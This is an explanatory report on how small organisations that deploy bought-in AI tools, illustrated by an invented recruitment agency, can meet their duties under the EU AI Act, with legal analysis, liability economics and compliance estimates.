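# Making AI safety obligations workable for small organisations that deploy but do not build models

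## What must a small organisation do when it uses AI it did not build?

Many organisations buy the artificial intelligence they use, such as exam-scoring software for a school, a scan-reading tool for a clinic or a website chatbot for a charity. In the European Union, the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, gives these buyers legal duties separate from those of the companies that build the systems. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, softened some of the Act's rules and postponed others.

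Most companies in the EU are small or medium-sized, and most of those are micro or small enterprises, according to the regulation's recitals (the numbered reasons that precede the articles). A rule for every business that uses AI therefore applies to many organisations with no compliance department. There is little direct evidence yet on how they cope, partly because the heaviest duties do not start until December 2027. But small firms have long dealt with comparable demands, including data protection law, food safety rules, cybersecurity rules and management-system standards. A management-system standard, such as ISO 9001 for quality, prescribes how an organisation plans, records, checks and improves its work, but not what it produces. Much of what the AI Act requires of a buyer is similar, such as putting someone in charge, keeping records, and watching what happens and acting on it.

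### Deployers, providers and one invented agency

The Act calls an organisation that uses an AI system a "deployer". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives the Article 3 definition as a person or body using an AI system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. The definition has no size threshold, so it covers sole traders and parish charities.

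A "provider" develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name or trademark, whether or not anyone pays for it. Colorado's legislators use "developer" for much the same role. The supplier is whoever sells or licenses the system to the deployer. This is usually the provider but can be a reseller.

In this report, a small organisation is one with fewer than 50 staff, except where a law or study sets another limit. The EU's category of small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) goes up to 249 staff. The Act's concessions to SMEs mostly help those that build AI systems, for instance by allowing simpler technical documentation.

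As an invented example, a recruitment agency in the EU has 12 people: the owner, nine consultants, an office manager and a bookkeeper. None of them is a lawyer or an IT specialist. The agency finds candidates for client companies and uses three AI tools, all bought. One ranks CVs against a job description, one is a chatbot that answers questions on the agency's website, and one is a general assistant that staff use to draft emails, job advertisements and blog posts. The agency is the deployer of all three. Its clients receive only a shortlist and do not use the CV tool under their own authority, so the duties of a deployer stay with the agency.

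The legislators amended the dates in Articles 111 and 113 in July 2026, and for deployers the calendar now runs as follows.

| Date | What starts to bind deployers | Where it touches the agency |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Article 4, staff literacy (in softer wording since 27 July 2026); Article 5, banned practices | All three tools |
| 2 August 2026 | Article 50, disclosure of deep fakes and of some published text | The assistant |
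| 2 December 2026 | Article 5, new ban on sexual images made without consent and on child sexual abuse material | The assistant, in principle |
| 2 December 2027 | Articles 26 and 27, for high-risk uses on the Act's list | The CV tool (Article 26 only) |
| 2 August 2028 | Article 26, for high-risk AI built into regulated products | None; a clinic's AI-equipped medical device |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk systems already on the market and intended for public authorities | None; a state school's exam-scoring tool |

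### Duties that come with every tool

Article 4 of the Act covers AI literacy, the skills and knowledge people need to use AI with an understanding of its risks. Until July 2026, deployers had to ensure, to their best extent, a "sufficient level" of AI literacy among their staff. Now they must take measures to support its development, but are expressly not required to guarantee any particular level in any individual. Legislators made the change because, according to recital 8, data indicated that the stricter version added a compliance burden, particularly for smaller enterprises.

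The remaining duty is light, but the measures must take account of what staff already know, the setting in which they use the system, and the people on whom they use it. The agency therefore cannot sensibly give everyone the same slide deck. A consultant who reads CV rankings needs to know what the score measures and how it goes wrong, while the bookkeeper needs to know not to trust the assistant's arithmetic. The article also covers people who are not on the payroll but operate AI on the agency's behalf, such as a freelancer who maintains the chatbot. It does not require a set number of training hours or a certificate. The Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply.

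Article 5 lists practices that nobody may engage in, and most of the bans cover use as well as sale. The banned practices include manipulating people in ways likely to cause significant harm, exploiting vulnerabilities such as age or disability, and sorting individuals by biometric data to deduce their race, religion or sexual orientation. A recruiter is most likely to run into the ban on inferring emotions in the workplace, which has exceptions only for medical and safety reasons. If the agency's CV supplier offered an add-on that reads nervousness from candidates' faces in video interviews, the agency should decline it, because an interview is close enough to the workplace that the ban probably covers it.

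The newest ban, in force since 2 December 2026, covers child sexual abuse material and realistic sexual images of identifiable people who did not consent. A deployer breaks it only by using a system for the purpose of making such material. Under recital 12, accidental output is not a breach, and neither is using a poorly safeguarded image tool for ordinary work. The provider has the duty to build in safeguards.

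### The website chatbot

Article 50(1) requires the provider of a chatbot, not the business that deploys it, to design the system so that people learn, no later than their first interaction, that they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The deployer's own disclosure duties, in paragraphs 3 and 4, concern other things. An agency that subscribes to a ready-made chatbot therefore has little to do under Article 50 beyond leaving the supplier's notice in place.

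Relying on the exception for obvious cases would be risky. According to *Always read the label*, a commentary by the law firm Reed Smith, the Commission's guidelines on Article 50 take a relatively strict view of it. Even on a looser view, a chatbot called Julia with a photograph of a smiling woman would be unlikely to count as an obvious case.

If the agency instead pays a web studio to build a chatbot and launches it under the agency's name, the agency would be responsible for the notice as the provider. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a page of questions and answers, repeats that those who have a system developed and put it into service under their own name are providers. It is less clear whether the agency becomes a provider by putting its logo on an off-the-shelf chatbot, because the definition depends on who had the system developed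 as well as whose name it carries.

If the chatbot starts to question applicants and decide who goes through to a consultant, it is being used for recruitment, and the rules for the CV tool apply.

These disclosure rules have applied since 2 August 2026, and their start was not delayed for the guidance. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), dated 20 July, approved the guidelines in substance but deferred formal adoption until every language version was ready. Small organisations therefore had less than two weeks with an English draft before the duties began. The Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), a web page last updated on 5 November, now describes the guidelines as adopted and offers them in most EU languages.

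### The general assistant

Article 50(4) places two disclosure duties on the agency as a user of generative AI. One concerns deep fakes, which are AI-generated or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. This definition is wider than the popular one, so it would cover a realistic picture of a client's actual office hosting a staff party that never took place, as well as a fabricated video of the owner welcoming candidates. Whoever publishes such material must disclose that AI generated or manipulated it. For evidently artistic or satirical work, a discreet notice is enough.

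The other duty covers text and is easy to satisfy. It applies only to text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, and it does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. It probably covers a blog post on changes to the minimum wage but not an ordinary job advertisement. The agency does not need to label the blog post if a consultant reads the draft properly and the agency takes editorial responsibility for it. If the agency lets the assistant post such articles unread, it must label them.

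Article 50(2) requires providers of generative systems, not the agency, to mark the systems' output in a machine-readable format. Providers of systems already on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply, so the assistant's pictures and text should by now carry such marks.

Ranking candidates is a high-risk use, unlike drafting emails. If consultants paste CVs into the assistant and ask for the best five, the agency could become a provider of a high-risk system and take on far more duties.

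### The CV-ranking tool

The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because its use appears in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive areas such as hiring, education and credit, or because it is a safety component of a regulated product such as a medical device. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example of a listed use.

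On 19 May 2026, the Commission issued draft guidelines on which AI systems are high-risk, and it took comments until 23 June, according to the legal blog Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026). The draft treats tools that score, rank or shortlist candidates as high-risk, and covers freelancers and platform workers as well as employees, according to *Employment Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. An agency that only places contractors is therefore not exempt. The test is whether the output materially influences the decision, according to DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, and a system that heavily influences who advances may be high-risk even when a person formally decides. Under the draft, a tool that ranks 300 CVs for consultants who open only the top 20 would be high-risk.

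From 2 December 2027, then, Article 26 would require the following of the agency.

It must use the tool according to the provider's instructions, and take technical and organisational measures to ensure that its staff do so. If the instructions limit the tool to office jobs, consultants may not use it on lorry drivers' CVs.

It must assign human oversight, meaning supervision by a person with the training, information and authority to overrule the system. The Act also requires that this person have the necessary support. In a firm of 12, the owner or a senior consultant will do this on top of their normal work. The agency may organise the oversight as it likes, so long as it carries out the oversight measures the provider has indicated.

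It must check that the input data are relevant and sufficiently representative, to the extent that it controls them. The agency controls which CVs go in and in what form, so if it supplied a batch of scanned documents that the tool could only partly read, it would have caused the problem.

The organisation must monitor the tool's performance, guided by the instructions, and pass relevant findings to the provider. If it has reason to think that the tool poses a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must stop using it and tell the provider or distributor and the national market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the Act. After a "serious incident" it must inform the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. A CV tool is unlikely to injure anyone, but it could still cause a serious incident.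 In Osborne Clarke's text of Article 3, the term includes a malfunction that leads directly or indirectly to a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. A ranking tool that unlawfully marks down women would plausibly qualify, though the agency would have to notice the problem before it could report it.

The organisation must keep any logs it controls that the system generates automatically, for a period suited to the tool's purpose and for at least six months, unless another law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

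The agency must also tell candidates when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. Under a separate paragraph, an employer must inform affected workers and their representatives before using such a system at the workplace. Candidates for other companies' jobs are not the agency's workers, so this second requirement applies only if the agency uses the system on its own workers, such as temps on its payroll whom it matches to assignments.

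Finally, it must cooperate with the authorities when they act on the system. Public bodies must also register their use of a listed high-risk system in an EU database, and they may not use one whose provider has failed to register it. These rules apply to a municipal school but not to the agency.

Article 86 gives individuals the right to an explanation of decisions based on listed high-risk systems, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, a site that reproduces the consolidated law. Legislators did not postpone that article, but they did postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so it is doubtful whether a rejected candidate could use it before December 2027. Data protection law applies regardless of the AI Act's timetable.

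The same summary lists the maximum fines: €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for banned practices, and €15 million or 3% for most other breaches. For a small firm, the maximum is whichever amount is lower. If the agency turns over €1.5 million a year, it can be fined at most €105,000 for a banned practice and €45,000 for breaching Article 26.

### Who owes an impact assessment

An impact assessment is a written analysis, made before use, of whom a system could harm and how the organisation will prevent it. Article 27 of the Act requires some deployers to assess the impact on fundamental rights, and many small deployers wrongly fear that they are among them. The requirement covers public bodies and private entities that provide public services when they use almost any system on the high-risk list, except those for critical infrastructure. It also covers any deployer that uses AI to judge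 individuals' creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. The agency does not need an assessment, unless perhaps it runs a placement service on behalf of the state. A public school that uses AI to score entrance exams needs one, and so does a five-person lender that uses a credit-scoring tool.

In the assessment, the deployer describes the process in which it will use the system, how long and how often it will use it, and which groups of people the use is likely to affect. It then sets out the particular risks to those groups, drawing on the provider's information. It also describes its arrangements for human oversight and what it will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. It sends the result to the market surveillance authority on a standard template.

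The duty applies to the first use of a system, and a deployer could already rely on an earlier assessment of a similar case or one by the provider. The July 2026 changes made the duty somewhat easier to meet. A deployer that has written a data protection impact assessment, which EU privacy law requires for risky handling of personal data, can now refer to it or copy the relevant parts into the new assessment. The AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, must supply a questionnaire, including through an automated tool.

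Article 27 requires a rights assessment only for the listed uses. A clinic whose scanner is a medical device containing high-risk AI falls under Article 26 from August 2028, but the scanner does not trigger the assessment. Legislators moved industrial machinery to a section of Annex I where the deployer duties do not apply, and the safety requirements for AI in machines will instead come through EU machinery law. A joinery with an AI-guided saw therefore has no Article 26 duties for it.

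### Tools already on the market

The agency bought its CV tool in 2025, before the high-risk rules start to apply. Article 111 covers operators, which include deployers, of high-risk systems that were already on the market before the relevant start date. The Act applies to them only if the design of those systems later changes significantly. If the supplier leaves the design alone, the agency could keep using the tool after 2 December 2027 with none of the Article 26 duties. Under Recital 39, once a single unit of a type and model has lawfully reached the market, later units of the same type and model benefit too, so a competitor that first subscribes to the tool in 2029 would be in the same position. Article 5's bans apply regardless.

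It is hard to predict how long such an exemption would last, because suppliers update online software often and neither the article nor the recital makes clear whether retraining a ranking model is a significant change of design. The recital is also inconsistent, since it refers to an unchanged design in one place and a significant change in another. The agency could not see such a change from outside, so it would learn that it had duties under Article 26 only if its supplier told it. It would therefore be safer for the agency to plan for December 2027.

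The rules are stricter for high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities. Their providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed since purchase.

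## Why put duties on the user of an AI system and not only on its builder?

From December 2027, the recruitment agency will probably have legal duties for a CV-ranking tool that it cannot inspect or change. Supporters of such duties point out that the agency controls how the tool is used. It decided to rank people with software, picks the vacancies, feeds in the CVs, and knows whether its consultants read down the list or call only the top five. The builder knows none of this. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues more generally that users understand best how they will use a system, and so what they risk if it fails, but may not know about limitations that others further back in the supply chain have already found.

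By the same reasoning, the agency should not be held responsible for what it cannot influence. If the builder trained the model on the past decisions of companies that preferred to hire men, that preference is now in the model, and a firm of 12 can only notice it, work around it or cancel the subscription. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) divides an AI product into layers, from the computing hardware up to the records of what the system did, and assigns liability for a failure to whoever controls the layer where it happened. Under this rule, paperwork that names a small firm as owner of the finished system would not by itself make the firm responsible for the underlying model.

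The EU's rules roughly follow this pattern, since the agency's duties come on top of heavier ones for the provider. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) supports rules that follow the chain from provider to deployer and give each link "the share of responsibility it can bear", but criticises them for not going further back, to the many people whose decisions shaped the model.

### The cheapest cost avoider

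Long before today's AI systems, legal scholars asked who should carry a risk. In 1970 Guido Calabresi argued that when any of several people could have prevented an accident, the law should hold liable the one who could have done so at the lowest cost, the "cheapest cost avoider". Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998), in a survey for the *Encyclopedia of Law & Economics*, explain the reasoning. If bargaining were free, the people at risk would pay whoever could prevent the harm most cheaply. But nobody can negotiate in advance with everyone who might injure them, so the courts should place the cost directly on the cheapest cost avoider, whether injurer, victim or third party.

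Calabresi and Hirschoff (1972), in *Hacia un test para determinar la responsabilidad objetiva*, the Spanish translation of a *Yale Law Journal* article, made the test easier to apply. A court has to decide only who was in the best position to compare the cost of the accident with the cost of avoiding it and to act on that comparison, not which precautions were worth taking. They add that the person best placed to make the comparison is not always the one best placed to act on it, and the court must then weigh one advantage against the other. Small deployers are often better placed to compare than to act. For example, a consultant may see that the tool keeps ranking people with career breaks at the bottom, but only the builder can change the model.

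Calabresi and Hirschoff also describe how a rule can lead the wrong party to take precautions. Suppose that an injurer could prevent a $100 accident for $5 and the victim could prevent it for $50. If the law denies compensation to victims who could have protected themselves, the injurer may skip the $5 measure and rely on the victim to spend $50, which is $45 more than necessary. Critics of deployer duties similarly worry that builders may leave a cheap repair undone if thousands of customers must check the output anyway.

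The test suits accidents that one party can prevent alone. Often both need to take care, and Schäfer and Schönenberger treat that case separately. If x is the builder's care and y the deployer's (they write of an injurer and a victim), the aim is to minimise

c(x) + c(y) + d(x, y),

where c is the cost of taking care and d the expected harm. Each side should add care until another euro of it would prevent only a euro's worth of harm. If the builder pays for all harm whatever the deployer does, the deployer has no financial reason to take any care. Splitting the bill in fixed shares does not solve this, because each side then saves only part of the harm it prevents. Rules that set a standard of care work better, provided the standard is right. This is the best economic argument for giving the builder and the user separate duties, although Article 26 of the AI Act prescribes conduct beforehand,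 whereas these authors discuss who pays afterwards.

### Four harms, and who could prevent them

Whether the builder or the user can more easily prevent a chatbot's wrong answer to a customer depends on the cause of the error. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10,000 firms use the same chatbot and it muddles dates, so customers turn up on the wrong day. The builder could fix this for €50,000, while a yearly check by every firm at €100 each would cost €1 million a year, so the builder is the cheapest cost avoider. But if the agency's chatbot quotes last year's cancellation fee because the owner forgot to update the web page it draws on, the owner could have prevented the error in five minutes, whereas the builder would have had to ask all 10,000 firms about their fees.

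Either the builder or the agency can cause a discriminatory ranking, so both need to take care. The builder chooses the training data and can test the model on far more applications than an agency will handle. The agency sets the criteria and decides whether anyone looks beyond the top 20 names. If a consultant tells the tool to prefer unbroken employment, it will mark down women who took time out to raise children, however carefully the builder tested it.

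Who can prevent a data leak depends on how the data got out. Only the agency could have stopped a consultant from pasting 300 CVs into a personal account on a free assistant, but it can do almost nothing if a model reproduces personal data from its training material. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) gives the second kind of leak as an example of a risk that developers can reduce in the model more reliably than downstream firms can by each adding overlapping safeguards.

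The case for putting duties on the builder is clearest for misuse of a dangerous capability, such as a model's ability to break into computer networks. A clinic that uses the model to write appointment letters can do little about that danger beyond keeping its own account secure. According to *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), economic studies, including work by Buiten and co-authors and by Price and Cohen, tend to find that developers are the least-cost avoiders. Operators matter less as models become more autonomous, or as the gap widens between what the developer and the operator know. Buiten, de Streel and Peitz likewise write in *The Law and Economics of AI Liability* (2022) that partly autonomous systems shift control from users to producers.

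The newest US laws on the most capable models fit this analysis. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, require developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Both laws bind only developers, so the clinic has no duties under either.

### The case for regulating only the builder

Opponents of deployer duties can argue that there are too many deployers to inspect. An authority that inspected ten firms every working day would need about four centuries to inspect a million, and the EU has many more small businesses than that. There are far fewer builders. A correction to a hosted model also reaches every customer at once, including those who have never heard of the AI Act, whereas a duty on users depends on each of them learning about it and finding time to comply.

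Small firms also respond less reliably to the threat of liability. Schäfer and Schönenberger point out that people who could cause more damage than they could pay for take too little care, because they do not face the full cost. A sole trader with few assets is in that position. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) cites an earlier result by Hay and Spier that making users solely liable for harm to others works well if they can pay for the harm and can see how much the manufacturer invested in safety. Small AI deployers usually lack both the money and the information.

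Duties on users can also misplace blame. *Regulating AI Agents* cites evidence that software providers have in some settings shifted risk management onto end users, which can undermine it when the people responsible lack practical control. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the same problem inside an organisation, where the person who approves the last step is exposed to blame instead of the designer of the component that caused the error. In the agency, that person would be the senior consultant assigned to human oversight. Similarly, Austria's data protection regulator held a website's owner, not Google, responsible for data that Google Analytics sent to the United States.

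Few of these critics would exempt users altogether. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) would replace the AI Act's complex high-risk category with a joint duty on developers and deployers to correct unlawful outcomes quickly, and would bar developers from passing that duty down the chain by contract. But it would place liability first on a deployer who adapts an open model for a specific purpose. The blame argument therefore supports strict duties for builders, and limits on passing them on by contract, more than it supports exempting users. Users may still need information from the supplier before they can meet their own duties.

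De Chiara and colleagues built a theoretical model to work out when users should be liable. In it, an expert such as a doctor or lawyer chooses between a safe course and a risky one that could harm a client, and can ask an AI system for advice. The system is reliable with probability ρ and otherwise its advice is a coin toss, so it is right with probability (1 + ρ)/2, or nine times in ten if ρ is 0.8. The expert can pay for an imperfect check of the advice. The builder can spend money to raise ρ, but the expert cannot see how much.

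Making the expert user liable gives them the right incentive to check, but gives the builder no reason to improve the system. Making the builder liable has the opposite effects, and may also tempt users to use AI partly to offload responsibility. On this analysis, user liability is worth having only if it makes users check and their checking makes a difference. Once the technology is accurate enough, checking is no longer worthwhile and the builder should be liable. Before that point, greater accuracy can make matters worse, because people stop checking while they still should. A compromise, in which the builder pays unless the user failed to check, further narrows the case for user liability, but courts would have to be able to establish whether the user had checked.

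### Invented citations in court

Lawyers are a good test of whether responsibility makes users check. They had to vouch for their filings long before AI, their opponents have good reason to look for mistakes, and judges can punish them. The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which two New York lawyers filed a submission citing at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, they explained that their research subscription gave them limited access to federal precedents, a problem a large firm would be less likely to have. They stood by the fake cases when challenged, and in June 2023 the judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

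Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches at HEC Paris, keeps this database of decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI, plus a few in which the AI use was only alleged. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reported a count of 2,334 on 23 November. The database omits fake citations that no court noticed. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) notes that most of the cases involve people representing themselves and more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. People who represent themselves in a private dispute would probably not count as deployers under the AI Act, because their use is personal.

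Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, looked up the firms behind 114 US cases that she downloaded from the database in October 2025, leaving out people without a lawyer. Of the 129 firms and public bodies, 50.4% were solo practices and 39.5% had between 2 and 25 lawyers. These figures do not show that small firms are more careless than large ones, because Pfefferkorn did not compare them with the number of filings that each kind of firm makes, and she notes that small and solo practices dominate the profession. Large firms make these mistakes too. AEI's *A Ceaseless Struggle* recounts how Sullivan & Cromwell, one of New York's most prestigious firms, apologised to a federal judge for a filing with invented citations, as newspapers reported in April 2026.

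The quarterly numbers are now falling. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools, which supports those who think builders should fix the problems. He also thinks there are not many cases, all things considered. But the improvement has not been steady. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* tested eight generations of free ChatGPT models on about 100 legal drafting prompts. GPT-4o did much better than GPT-3.5, but the later GPT-5.1, now superseded, still invented 6.57% of its citations. Courts also punished lawyers and issued new rules during these years, and the effect of those measures cannot be separated from that of better software using the database.

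Software can look up whether a case exists, but the errors that remain may be harder for a builder to remove. According to Hicks, even the strongest models sometimes concede a point the client did not need to give up, or drop a strong argument from an earlier filing, and it takes a lawyer who knows the client and the case to catch this.

Outside law, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 of those from 2025 did not exist. They were especially common among small and early-career author teams, which, like small organisations, may have nobody to spare for checking. Journals and preprint servers caught only a fraction of the errors. Customers of a small charity or clinic are even less likely than journal editors to check what an AI system produced, and mistakes there seldom lead to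 a published judgment that someone like Charlotin could count.

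## Which duties can a small deployer carry out with its own staff?

The recruitment agency cannot retrain its CV-ranking tool, but few of its duties require anything like that. Most involve a list, a notice, a training session or a folder of records, and an office manager who already handles payroll and fire drills could do much of the work. A small firm will find it harder to judge how much it needs to do and to get information that the supplier holds.

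The table covers eight such tasks at the agency, which has 12 people and three AI tools. The hours are rough estimates and exclude supervising the CV tool and testing it for bias, which require other skills.

| Task | Who holds the information | How often | A sufficient version at the agency | Hours, first year (estimate) | Hours, later years (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory of AI uses | Every member of staff | Quarterly update | A spreadsheet with a row for each use | 10 | 4 |
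| Notices | The agency; the supplier for the chatbot | Once, then a yearly check | A few sentences in each advertisement and application receipt | 4 | 1 |
| Training | Staff; the supplier for the tools' limits | Yearly, and for new starters | An hour for everyone, a second hour for users of the CV tool | 28 | 14 |
| Following instructions | The supplier | At each major update | One page of rules | 7 | 2 |
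| Logs | Mostly the supplier | Monthly | Exported logs and a line in each vacancy file | 8 | 6 |
| Incident reports | Staff and candidates | When something goes wrong | One named person and one shared list | 2 | 1 |
| Complaints | Candidates, the agency, the supplier | When one arrives | One inbox, and a consultant who rereads the CV | 2, plus 1 per complaint | 1 per complaint |
| Data protection impact assessment | The agency and the supplier | Once, then a yearly review | Four to six pages | 16 | 3 |

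The total is 77 hours in the first year, about two weeks of one person's time, and 31 hours in each later year. Each complaint adds an hour. Training is the largest item because it takes everybody off other work. The hours for instructions, logs and the impact assessment could easily double if the supplier doesn't answer questions.

### Why the inventory comes first

The AI Act does not require a private firm to keep a list of its AI tools, but the agency needs one to apply the articles that do bind it. Its duties depend on whether a piece of software contains AI, what staff use it for, and whether the agency counts as deployer or provider. An owner who does not know that consultants paste CVs into a free chatbot cannot train them for that use, tell candidates about it, or answer an inspector accurately.

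In *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe*, Okoro and Radeljić (2026) looked at how organisations in South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya and Egypt could prepare for the Act. They point out that some compliance materials assume an organisation already has an inventory of its AI systems and can get the documents it needs to classify them, which is more likely in a multinational than in a smaller institution. Their own seven-step plan puts the inventory before classifying roles and risks. Their work is a desk study, but the reasoning applies equally to an agency inside the EU.

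Even much larger organisations can struggle to decide what belongs on the list. In 2023 the Dutch interior ministry paid for pilots in which public bodies assessed how their algorithms affected fundamental rights. *FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis and colleagues, 2024) reports that some bodies were eager to take part but had trouble choosing a system, mainly because they could not always tell whether a technology involved an algorithm or affected anyone's rights.

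Staff also bring in tools the owner never chose. In an August 2025 Cybernews survey of more than 1,000 US employees, 59% said they used AI tools their company had not approved, as did 93% of executives and senior managers, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows*. *Shadow AI Is the Silent Data Risk Taking Over Workplaces* reports that three-quarters of those using unapproved tools admitted to sharing potentially sensitive information, such as customer details, and 57% said their manager supported the practice.

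Later surveys give similar or higher figures. Upwork, a freelance marketplace, found in March and April 2026 that 55% of full-time US employees used unapproved tools, according to the Miami Herald's *Your employees’ hidden AI habits that put your business at risk*. HRD's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows* reports that 76% of 1,020 employees surveyed in May 2026 used tools they had found themselves. Microsoft's *Rise in ‘Shadow AI’ tools raising security concerns for UK organisations* puts the British figure at 71% for use at some time and 51% for weekly use. Lenovo's survey found that only up to a third used AI without IT oversight, but it covered only organisations with at least 1,000 workers, according to HRD's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls*.

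These numbers are not strictly comparable, because "unapproved", "found for themselves" and "without IT oversight" mean different things. Several of the sponsors sell AI products or services. "Unapproved" is also a poor fit for small firms. Where a firm has no approval procedure, either every tool counts as unapproved or the owner's informal agreement counts as approval.

Evidence from small firms supports the general point. Clarke's *Employees Are Exploring AI Tools on Their Own* cites a survey by the US Chamber of Commerce Foundation and Ipsos, which found that half of workers at US small businesses use AI at work, and that many started on their own initiative. In Ireland, 42% of smaller organisations and 44% of large ones report active use, and the large ones are no further ahead on AI policies, according to Trinity College Dublin's *AI Economy Report 2026*. If the rates of 55% to 76%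 held at the agency, seven to nine of its 12 people would be using AI tools the owner did not pick.

Making the list takes more tact than technical skill. The office manager asks each person which tools they use, on whose account, for what, and with what data, and promises that nobody will get into trouble for their answers. The owner should answer first, given the figure for senior managers. The office manager then checks card statements for subscriptions and existing software for AI features added by updates, such as automatic minutes in a video-call program. Each use gets its own row, so if staff use the general assistant both to draft emails and to rank CVs, it gets two rows.

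The last column records the agency's role, which can change without anyone noticing. *Responsible AI in Business* (2026), a German guide for small and medium-sized firms, says that a company running a language model on its own servers for its own employees generally counts as a provider, even if it makes no substantial modifications. This is the guide's interpretation, not settled law, but if the agency's IT contractor installs a free model on the office server, the owner should ask whether the agency has become a provider.

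A list made once soon goes out of date. In early 2026, the research firm Gartner found that 88% of employees whose company gave them AI tools also used personal ones for work, mostly to save time, according to Dynamic Business. Buying everyone a licence for an approved assistant will therefore not stop all use of personal tools, so the office manager should ask staff again each quarter.

### Notices

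From December 2027 the agency must tell candidates that a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them. The Act does not prescribe the wording, and a few sentences would probably do: "We use software to rank applications. A consultant decides whom to put forward. If you would like a person to read your CV again, write to this address." The agency can publish this only if it is true. If consultants never open the CVs below the top 20, the ranking alone determines the outcome for everyone else, and the agency must change either the notice or the practice.

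There is little evidence yet on whether people notice such statements or act on them. The disclosure rules for chatbots and deep fakes are only months old, and the duty to inform candidates has not begun. The nearest comparison is privacy policies, which few people read. People may be more likely to read a three-sentence notice, but the risk that they will overlook it is a good reason to put it in the job advertisement and in the email confirming an application, as well as at the foot of the website.

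The agency can also collect its own evidence by having consultants ask the next 20 candidates they interview whether they knew that software had ranked them. If 15 say no, the notice has failed, and moving it takes ten minutes. The tool will have ranked these candidates highly, so their answers won't show whether rejected candidates would use the address, but every applicant will have received the same notice.

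### Training

In the May 2026 survey, 19% of employees said they received comprehensive training with time set aside for it, and 21% said they had clear guidelines for their own role, according to HRD. More than half said their employer supplied no AI tools, or only free public ones. So most employers have little in place to build on, and the softened Article 4 does not require much of them.

*Responsible AI in Business* recommends basic awareness for everyone who uses software with AI functions, including video-call programs that transcribe meetings. It recommends further training by role for riskier uses. The guide came out before Article 4 was softened, so a firm that follows it will probably do more than the article now requires.

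The agency's common hour should cover which tools people may use, on which accounts, what they may not paste into them, and whom to tell when something looks wrong. The rule about accounts matters because, according to the guide, consumer chatbots may use what people type to improve the model unless they opt out, while suppliers say business versions do not do so by default. A consultant can follow that rule without knowing how a language model works. A real mistake made at the agency that week will teach more than a general slide about hallucinations.

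In the second hour, the nine consultants and the owner go through the CV tool's instructions and limits. With six hours of preparation, the total is the 28 hours shown in the table. The slides and a dated attendance list should be enough of a record.

If training consists of prohibitions, staff will probably stop following it as soon as they get busy. If people use their own tools to save time, as Gartner found, the trainer should ask them which tasks the approved tools do badly, and the owner should consider paying for better ones.

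### Instructions and logs

Somebody at the agency has to read the supplier's instructions, which takes patience but no technical knowledge. A senior consultant spends three hours reading them and two more writing a one-page summary of which kinds of job the tool suits, which languages it reads, which file formats it handles badly, and what a score does and does not measure. The consultant checks the instructions again whenever the supplier announces a major update.

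If the agency departs from the instructions, it breaches Article 26. Okoro and Radeljić note that an organisation that changes a system's intended purpose may also acquire the responsibilities of a provider. The agency would run this risk if it used the CV tool to decide which of its own consultants to dismiss and the supplier had never offered the tool for that purpose.

The supplier's servers hold most of the log data. Article 26 covers only the logs that the deployer controls, so the agency should first ask the supplier in writing what the tool records, for how long, and whether customers can export it. If they can, the office manager exports the file once a month. If they can't, the agency keeps the supplier's reply in the folder to show why it has no logs. The agency must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, but data protection law forbids keeping personal data longer than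 needed, so it should set a period and write down the reason.

An automatic log may not show which criteria a consultant chose or who looked at the results. The consultant can write both in the vacancy file in about a minute, which adds up to three hours a year for 180 vacancies. These notes will be more useful than the log when a candidate complains.

### Incidents and complaints

The procedure for serious incidents fits on one page. It lists the person staff should tell, contact details for the supplier and the market surveillance authority, and who may stop use of the tool. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, reports that the Commission has published draft guidance on serious incidents with a proposed reporting form. The agency has no duty to report before December 2027, so it can wait for the final version.

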